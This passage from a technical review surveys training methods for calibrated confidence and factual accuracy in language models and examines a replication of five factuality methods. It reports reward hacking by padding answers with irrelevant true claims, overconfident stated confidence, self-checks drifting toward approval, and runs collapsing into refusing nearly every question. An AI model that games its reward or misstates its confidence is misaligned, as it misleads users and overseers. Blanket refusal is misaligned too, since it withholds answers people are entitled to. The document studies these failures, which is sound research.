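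Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C directly rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. In PPO-C, the reward adjustment is proportional to $s-0.5$, where $s$ is the stated confidence. A model therefore does best by reporting 1 when its answer is likely to earn more than the average reward and 0 when it is likely to earn less, and never by reporting 0.7 when it is 70% sure.

### Making the true probability the best report

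Training on right-or-wrong labels doesn't teach a model to state its confidence accurately. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average whether it states 60% or 100%. Rewarding the model for abstaining teaches it only to judge whether its chance of being right is above the threshold for answering. A preference pair that ranks "Canberra, 90% sure" above "Sydney, 90% sure" doesn't teach it what confidence to state, because both answers have the same confidence.

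Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by subtracting the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Let $z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which simplifies to $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The average reward is then

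$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest at $q=p$, where the second term is zero. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 100% gives 0.20 and stating 0% gives 0.

The reward needs both the Brier penalty and the point for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When the point for correctness is included, that strategy scores 0, which is less than the average score for answers that have some chance of being correct and are stated with accurate confidence.

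The logarithmic loss also makes $q=p$ the best report, but its penalty can exceed the point for a correct answer. At $p=0.6$, an honest report would earn $0.6-0.67=-0.07$ on average, so the model would do better by naming Atlantis at 0% confidence. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues called their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They started with the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The table compares RLCR with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward. It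 covers HotpotQA and six datasets the models hadn't trained on, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 58% |
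| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and almost exactly 100% on the other datasets, which means the model had stopped expressing doubt, much like the Llama model trained with a biased reward model. Isha Puri, one of the paper's lead authors, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time."

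The model's token probabilities still contained some information about its errors. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 72%, compared with 50%, which is chance, for its stated confidence.

RLCR removed most of the overconfidence on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the other model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

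An average ECE of 0.21 on new datasets is still high. Damani and colleagues found that the trained model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. HotpotQA supplies documents, so the 0.03 is evidence about judging incomplete documents rather than recalling facts from memory.

A developer who already grades a model's own answers needs no new labels to add the Brier penalty. The grade that marks "Sydney" as a negative is the $z$ in the formula, and the model only has to state a confidence with each sample. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that explicitly targets confidence as the leading approach to more reliable answers.

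### Better answers, fewer admitted mistakes

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, tested whether DPO on a model's own errors makes it better at recognising them. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generate up to five solutions to each of 2,000 GSM8K problems. They then trained one version of the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another to prefer accurate verdicts on a proposed answer ("PASS" if it was right, "FAIL" if it was wrong). Each version then solved new problems and checked its own answers.

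| Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers it flagged | Correct answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verification | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both kinds of training made the model less likely to flag its own mistakes. Training on solutions reduced the number of wrong answers, but the share of all answers that were wrong and not flagged by the model's own check rose from 5.4% to 7.4%.

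The result for verification is more surprising, because that training was meant to improve the checking. It cut false alarms from 13.4% to 4.3%, but the model also labelled about 11% of its answers "FAIL", down from 23%. That looks like a general shift towards approval. If most of the proposed answers in the training data were correct, "PASS" would have been the preferred response in most of the pairs, which could explain the shift.

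The test was small, with 350 problems each for the untrained model and DPO on solutions, and 250 for DPO on verification. The percentages of flagged errors come from 59, 47 and 41 wrong answers. The drop of more than 20 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Results on arithmetic also may not hold for factual recall.

### Treating unreliable correct answers as negatives

RLCR gives credit for a correct answer with low confidence, whereas *Beyond Correctness* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses such answers as rejected examples. The paper's reward model, C2RM, is meant to keep small models from being rewarded for lucky guesses on science, mathematics and logic questions.

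He, Ren and colleagues sampled many answers to each question at a high temperature and counted how often each one appeared. They counted an answer as uncertain, or "low confidence", if it made up less than half of the samples, regardless of how hesitant its wording was. Only answers that were both correct and certain could be chosen. All wrong answers were rejected, as were correct but uncertain ones.

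They then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 46.8% to 53.1%, compared with 49.9% when the reward was a simple check of the final answer and 48.6% with a reward model trained on correctness alone. Much of the advantage came from FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning. On MATH500, training with the correctness-only reward model gave higher accuracy, 51.0% against 47.8%.

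He, Ren and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, so these results don't show whether the model became overconfident. The method does carry that risk, because a reward model is given only one answer at a time and has to predict from the text whether the answer was a consistent one. He, Ren and colleagues suggest that a variant trained on confidence alone had learned to recognise wording associated with uncertainty. A policy could then get a higher reward by removing the hedges from its guesses.

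The rule would also penalize some correct answers when the model only partly knows a fact. If a model answers "Canberra" in three samples out of eight, C2RM labels "Canberra" as a negative. With RLCR, "Canberra, 38% sure" gets a reward of about 0.62 and "Sydney, 38% sure" gets about -0.14, so the correct answer still becomes more likely.

### Matching confidence to the model's own consistency

Stated confidence can also be dishonest in a different sense, when it doesn't match how consistently the model gives the same answer. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to make the two match. A model that answers "Sydney" 19 times out of 20 and states 95% confidence is perfectly faithful in this sense, though its answer is wrong.

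Their method, RLMF, uses GRPO with a reward mainly for faithfulness, plus smaller terms for correctness, accuracy-based calibration and format. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence, and sampling determines how consistent the model is about that sentence. The model also predicts what share of its scores are faithful. If its prediction is $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the measured share is $F_{\text{gold}}$, then

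$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than the group average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1+Z$. Suppose four of an answer's five scores are faithful, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.8, and the model predicted 0.5. Then $Z$ is 0.91, and that part of the advantage grows by a factor of 1.91. A perfect prediction would have doubled it. Answers below the average get no multiplier, so an accurate prediction can't make up for unfaithful scores.

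The training data were 2,000 PopQA questions, and the tests covered ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1. A lower Brier score means that the model's consistency better predicts whether its answers are right.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
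| Same rewards, no multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The multiplier made a large difference for Qwen and a smaller one for Llama. It also raised Llama's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26, so although Llama's stated confidence matched its consistency more closely, that consistency predicted correctness less well.

### Letting the user set the confidence target

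Kalai and colleagues' confidence target $t$ is the minimum confidence at which a model should answer. Explicit risk thresholding, an earlier attempt to train models to follow this target, used random targets and set the penalty for mistakes to match each one, but the model behaved almost the same whatever the target.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group with only two kinds of outcome, this division makes a 9-point penalty have the same effect as a 1-point penalty, so a 90% confidence target trains the model the same way as a 50% target. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and those groups were rare.

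Their method, RLEC, drops the division. A 9-point penalty can then dominate training, so RLEC also multiplies all the rewards for a given target $t$ by $(1-t)^b$, which leaves the answering threshold unchanged. The exponent $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 90%, the reward for a correct answer therefore falls from 1 to 0.1, and the penalty for a mistake shrinks from −9 to −0.9. With $b$ fixed at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and with $b$ fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the targets.

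He, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and HotpotQA. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the questions answered from about 68% to 81%. On average, the model still fell short of the 90% target.

The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model could answer only about 5% of questions correctly, accuracy fell below the target by an average of 38.1 points, compared with 38.9 for a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. RLEC reduced the number of wrong answers there, but the answers the model still gave were hardly more reliable. He, He and colleagues note that errors on such questions more often reflect missing knowledge, which makes it harder to separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't.

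A strict target can also leave a small model with very few questions to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) estimated the chance that OLMo 3 7B would correctly answer each of a set of TriviaQA training questions. At a target of 90%, the model should have answered only 3.3% of them, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

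## Why measured hallucination rates fall and whether the gains replicate

A hallucination rate can fall because a model gets more answers right, makes fewer claims or declines more often. A single percentage doesn't show which of these happened, and the same change can look large or small depending on the denominator.

### The arithmetic of a hallucination rate

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and declines 10. After training, it gets 38 right and 22 wrong, and declines 40. The table compares this with a model that learns ten more answers and still declines 10.

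| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 56% | 83% |
| Declines more | 38 | 22 | 40 | 22% | 37% | 35% |
| Knows more | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 44% | 80% |

The model that declines more has a much lower rate by every measure, although it gives fewer correct answers than before. It may still be the better model for many uses, since it lost 2 right answers and avoided 28 wrong ones. But the model that learned ten answers barely improves in the last column, from 83% to 80%. That column measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer, which depends very little on how much the model knows. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no refusals would score 100%, the worst possible rate.

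Amatya and colleagues tested the released model from KnowRL, the method that gives a point for abstaining, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Before training, the model declined 10.2% of them, got nine right and got 440 wrong. After training, it declined 93.0%, got two right and got 33 wrong. KnowRL's accuracy measure leaves out refusals, so the score rose from 2.00% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.71% (2 of 35). This rise is weak evidence that the remaining answers are more reliable, because a model that was still right 2% of the time would get at least two out of 35 right in about 15% of such tests.

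A rate can also fall because the grader misses more errors. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to stay faithful to supplied documents. The share of its answers judged to contain a hallucination fell from 3.29% to 1.02% on one set of questions, but the judge was the same reward model that had guided the training. In a separate test with human labels, that reward model caught only 65% of the hallucinated answers on question answering. The trained model could therefore have lowered its rate partly by making more of the errors that the reward model misses.

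### The five methods, and how FAITH works

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five factuality methods:

- FLAME adds factuality pairs to general preference pairs and trains with DPO.
- FactAlign applies KTO to whole answers and single sentences.
- KnowRL uses GRPO with a reward for correct answers and abstentions.
- FactGRPO is their name for Chen and colleagues' method, which rewards supported claims in long answers.
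- FAITH uses PPO and tells the model in its prompt how well it seems to know the answer.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each training question and checks whether any of them is correct and whether they all have the same meaning. Together, these checks give one of four "knowledge states". For a question about the capital of Australia, the four states might look as follows.

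| Six samples | Has the knowledge? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra six times | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra four times, Sydney twice | Yes | No |
| Sydney six times | No | Yes |
| Sydney three times, Melbourne three times | No | No |

"Honest" here only means that the samples agree, so a model with a firm misconception counts as honest.

The state goes into the prompt in words. SFT then trains the model to give the reference answer, and PPO continues from there with the reward

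$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{answer is correct}]+u(s)$$

where $u(s)$ is +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state $s$. At test time, a separate model predicts the state, so there is no need to sample six answers. A third model then reads three Wikipedia passages and corrects the answer if necessary.

As the formula is written, the second term, $u(s)$, is the same for every answer to a question, although Dong and colleagues present it as a way to reward the model for matching its answers to its knowledge. "Canberra" earns exactly one point more than "Sydney" in all four states, and the second term cancels in the constant $Z(x)$ of the exact solution. So in theory, the reward has the same optimal policy as a plain right-or-wrong reward. It also has no term for declining, so a refusal never earns more than a guess.

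The published results fit this reading fairly well. After ordinary SFT, Llama 3 8B answered 61.5% of the questions it was considered to know, averaged over three datasets. SFT with the states in the prompt raised this to 72.3%, so most of the gain came before reinforcement learning began. PPO raised it to 73.8% and retrieval to 74.3%.

### Results in the original setups

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method with its original base model and tests, using the released code, data and models where available. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. The table compares the main figures, in percent or points.

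| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography score compared with ordinary DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary DPO | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, $F_1@100$ after retraining Gemma 2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 5.7 |
| FactGRPO, precision of biographies | 25.9 to 47.1 | 35.8 to 36.9 |
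| FactGRPO, precision on factual instructions | 60.2 to 79.7 | 61.9 to 64.7 |
| FAITH, gain from PPO on questions considered known | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FactAlign's released model gives the best evidence of a real improvement. On 190 prompts, it made 32.4 supported claims per answer, up from 30.5 for the Llama 3 8B Instruct model it started from, and 12.0 unsupported claims, down from 14.7. The total number of claims hardly changed, so the model didn't improve just by making fewer claims. Its $F_1@100$ rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2).

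The FactAlign model got worse when Amatya and colleagues retrained it, but they had left out the general preference data that the original training mixed in. The FactAlign paper had also reported a small loss without that data. The factuality labels therefore don't seem to produce the gain by themselves.

The replicators retrained all four versions of FLAME's 70B model. The factuality gain over ordinary DPO replicated on biographies, at about half its published size, and on factual instructions, but not on FAVA. Almost all of the biography gain comes from avoiding the harm done by ordinary DPO. FLAME scored 54.2, ordinary DPO 51.6, and the SFT model before any preference training 53.9. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the replicators had to replace FLAME's reward models, which were never released, and the original GPT-4 judge, which had been retired.

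The FactGRPO result is weak evidence against the method. The run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and changed only a small *adapter*, a set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Before evaluating the trained model, Amatya and colleagues predicted a gain far below the published one, and they say the result only describes what a tenth of the training can do.

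The replication of FAITH left out the retrieval step and compared its results with the published version without retrieval. PPO clearly improved results on two of four datasets. The model almost never refused to answer, although the state predictor classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown. This would be expected, since SFT trains the model to always give an answer and the reward never favours declining. FAITH's "truthfulness" score gives credit for correct refusals, but with almost no refusals it is effectively plain accuracy.

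### Refusal collapse in KnowRL

Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL five times, and in four runs the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the questions. With KnowRL's answering threshold of 67%, refusing everything is close to the best policy on hard questions, so those four runs were, in a sense, the ones in which optimisation worked.

The fifth run kept refusals at about 0.2%. It used the learning rate given in the KnowRL paper and began with KnowRL's "cold start", a round of SFT that cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% in a test on 300 questions. This left GRPO with few sampled refusals to reinforce. With the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times higher than the paper's, the model collapsed even after the cold start.

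They also found a bug that removed the opening tag of the model's reasoning before the factuality check. This more than halved the number of facts the checker extracted. Fixing the bug didn't prevent the collapse, so the missing facts were not the cause.

### All five methods on one model

The original tests can't show which method is best, because no two papers used the same setup. So Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods and ran the same tests on each resulting model. The table gives the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 TruthfulQA questions, as percentages of all questions. The percentage of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals from 100%.

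| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 10.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 10.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 11.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 12.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 80.1 | 2.9 |

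None of the methods significantly increased the share of right answers on either test. FLAME made about a quarter fewer mistakes on SimpleQA because it declined to answer more often, and it got two fewer questions right.

FactGRPO's results on TruthfulQA show that a hallucination rate can be badly misleading. Wrong answers fell from 47.6% to 40.1% of all questions, and from 82% to 52% of the questions not answered correctly. A developer could advertise either figure as an improvement, even though the model lost almost half of its correct answers.

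For long answers, VeriScore checked the claims against web search results. A language model also labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The table gives the results for biographies.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, crediting only relevant claims | $F_1@20$, crediting only relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
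| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

Two figures in this table are significantly better than the untrained model's. One is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which improved because the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The other is FactGRPO's combined score on relevant claims, which rose by 1.7 points. That gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the number of claims expected of a full biography from 20 to 23.

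No method made a significant gain on the factual instructions from AlpacaEval. FAITH's precision there was 10.1%, compared with 61.8% for the untrained model, because FAITH gave one-word replies and the scoring gives zero to an answer with no checkable claims. Leaving those answers out raises its precision to 78.1% and moves it from last place to first.

### What the rewards encouraged

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favoured format, length or brevity more than factual accuracy. FAITH is the clearest case. Its SFT answers are short names and dates from question sets, and the model's answers had already shrunk to three words before PPO started. Accuracy was slightly higher when the prompt left out the model's knowledge state, at 5.8% on SimpleQA and 19.3% on TruthfulQA.

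FactGRPO's reward has a different weakness, because it counts true claims that don't answer the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version of the model trained without the reward's relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward. The relevance term is worth at most 0.1, so including it could not have outweighed the reward for the padding.

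They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The loophole certainly exists, but the evidence that training taught the model to use it is weaker. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, compared with 36% to 46% across the methods that write full answers. Discounting irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4.1 points for FactGRPO and 6.8 for the untrained model. On the factual instructions, it lowered precision more for FactGRPO (15.3 points) than for the untrained model (12.7). FactGRPO's average reward also rose only slightly during training, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80.

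Another test scored each model's answers with the other methods' rewards. Under FLAME's reward, the untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's answers scored highest under its own reward, but only because all the others lacked the required format and got the minimum score. If training doesn't raise a model's score on its own reward in these tests, it is unlikely to have made the model more factual.

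The choice between on-policy and offline training made little difference, but neither kind changed the models enough to show which is better. Amatya and colleagues compared each full method with its SFT stage alone, except for FactAlign, which has no SFT stage of its own. Preference training or reinforcement learning changed accuracy on the short questions by no more than 0.7 points. In FactGRPO, for example, 38 TruthfulQA answers went from wrong to right and 42 went from right to wrong. On long answers, precision changed by less than three points. So the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH on TruthfulQA came from SFT.

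### How much the measurements can show

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of them weren't claims, such as the bare song titles that VeriScore sometimes extracts and marks as supported. The two researchers agreed about the evidence on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore's labels matched their shared judgements 84% of the time.

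VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims that were supported. If its error rates in the audit applied to every claim, about 57% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies would be supported, not 35%. That 22-point correction is three times the largest gap between any two models that write full biographies. The relevance labels had a similar bias. People confirmed 99% of the claims labelled relevant but only 55% of those labelled irrelevant, so the penalty for padding is probably too large.

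These biases don't affect every model equally. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against Wikipedia articles, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from just below the untrained model to just above it, and for FactGRPO the difference was significant. This check may also filter out padding, since an article about Diego Suarez won't contain general facts about garden designers. FactGRPO is slightly ahead on both of the stricter tests, so there may be a small real gain.

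### The limits of the reproduction

The common test used one 8B model, small adapters, four English datasets and one training run per method. With a single run, a modest gain or loss could be due to luck. The SimpleQA comparison is also insensitive, because the untrained model got only 34 of the 1,000 questions right and declined most of the rest.

The common test was not a fair test of FLAME's central idea, which is to take the SFT answers for factual instructions from the model being trained. Amatya and colleagues instead reused answers that Llama 2 70B had written for their earlier reproduction. The 8B model may well have lacked some of the facts in those answers.

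They contacted all five groups of authors about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time the study appeared. It supplied the missing data for the retrieval step and confirmed that the configuration for Llama 3 was lost, but the reply came too late for the experiments.

Some evidence points the other way. The 6.5-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B in *Only Say What You Know* came from reinforcement learning on a VeriScore reward, the main ingredient of FactGRPO. The researchers were promoting a different method, so they had no incentive to make this one look good. The gain was much smaller for Qwen3-14B, from 67.5 to 69.2, and the smaller Qwen models didn't gain at all. VeriScore was both the reward and the test, so some of Llama's gain may come from fitting the metric rather than from better factuality. Still, Llama's gain suggests that longer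 training might have helped FactGRPO in the reproduction.

The same comparison includes training to abstain, which cut Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 30.2. When a model refuses a question that calls for a long answer, it withholds all the claims it would have got right.

The reproduction is therefore good evidence that a developer can't count on these methods to improve an 8B model on a modest budget, but much weaker evidence about what they would achieve with the full training their papers describe.

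### Hallucination rates of current models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes hallucination rates for the leading systems. Its factual test, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, as in the last column of the worked example above. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false.

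| Model | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |

The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the GPT figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The second page also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for the share of questions answered correctly. If that share were 65%, a hallucination rate of 59% would mean about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

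For two models, the published scores are enough to calculate the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59%.

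| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, and Carbon made far fewer mistakes. Which is better depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes mistakes. Carbon scores 8 points higher if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, but Fable 5.1 scores 9 points higher if there is no penalty.

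A model can guess less often without giving fewer correct answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. These figures predate version 1.1 of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy. The apparent rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore partly reflect the change in questions.

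When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The firm gave the same reason for penalising mistakes as Kalai and colleagues. Accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. With those weights, the model in the worked example would gain about 2.2 index points by declining more and 1.2 by learning ten more answers. The index has removed the incentive to guess, but it may now reward developers more for caution than for knowledge.

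Readers can't tell from these scores how a developer trained a model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described some of the model's factuality data but not how much that data contributed. The gap between 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra could come from rewards for abstaining, a different choice of example answers or something unrelated to factuality. Small choices can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, FactGRPO's SFT stage used only 3,000 examples but cut the share of SimpleQA questions that Llama declined from 81% to 42% before reinforcement learning began.
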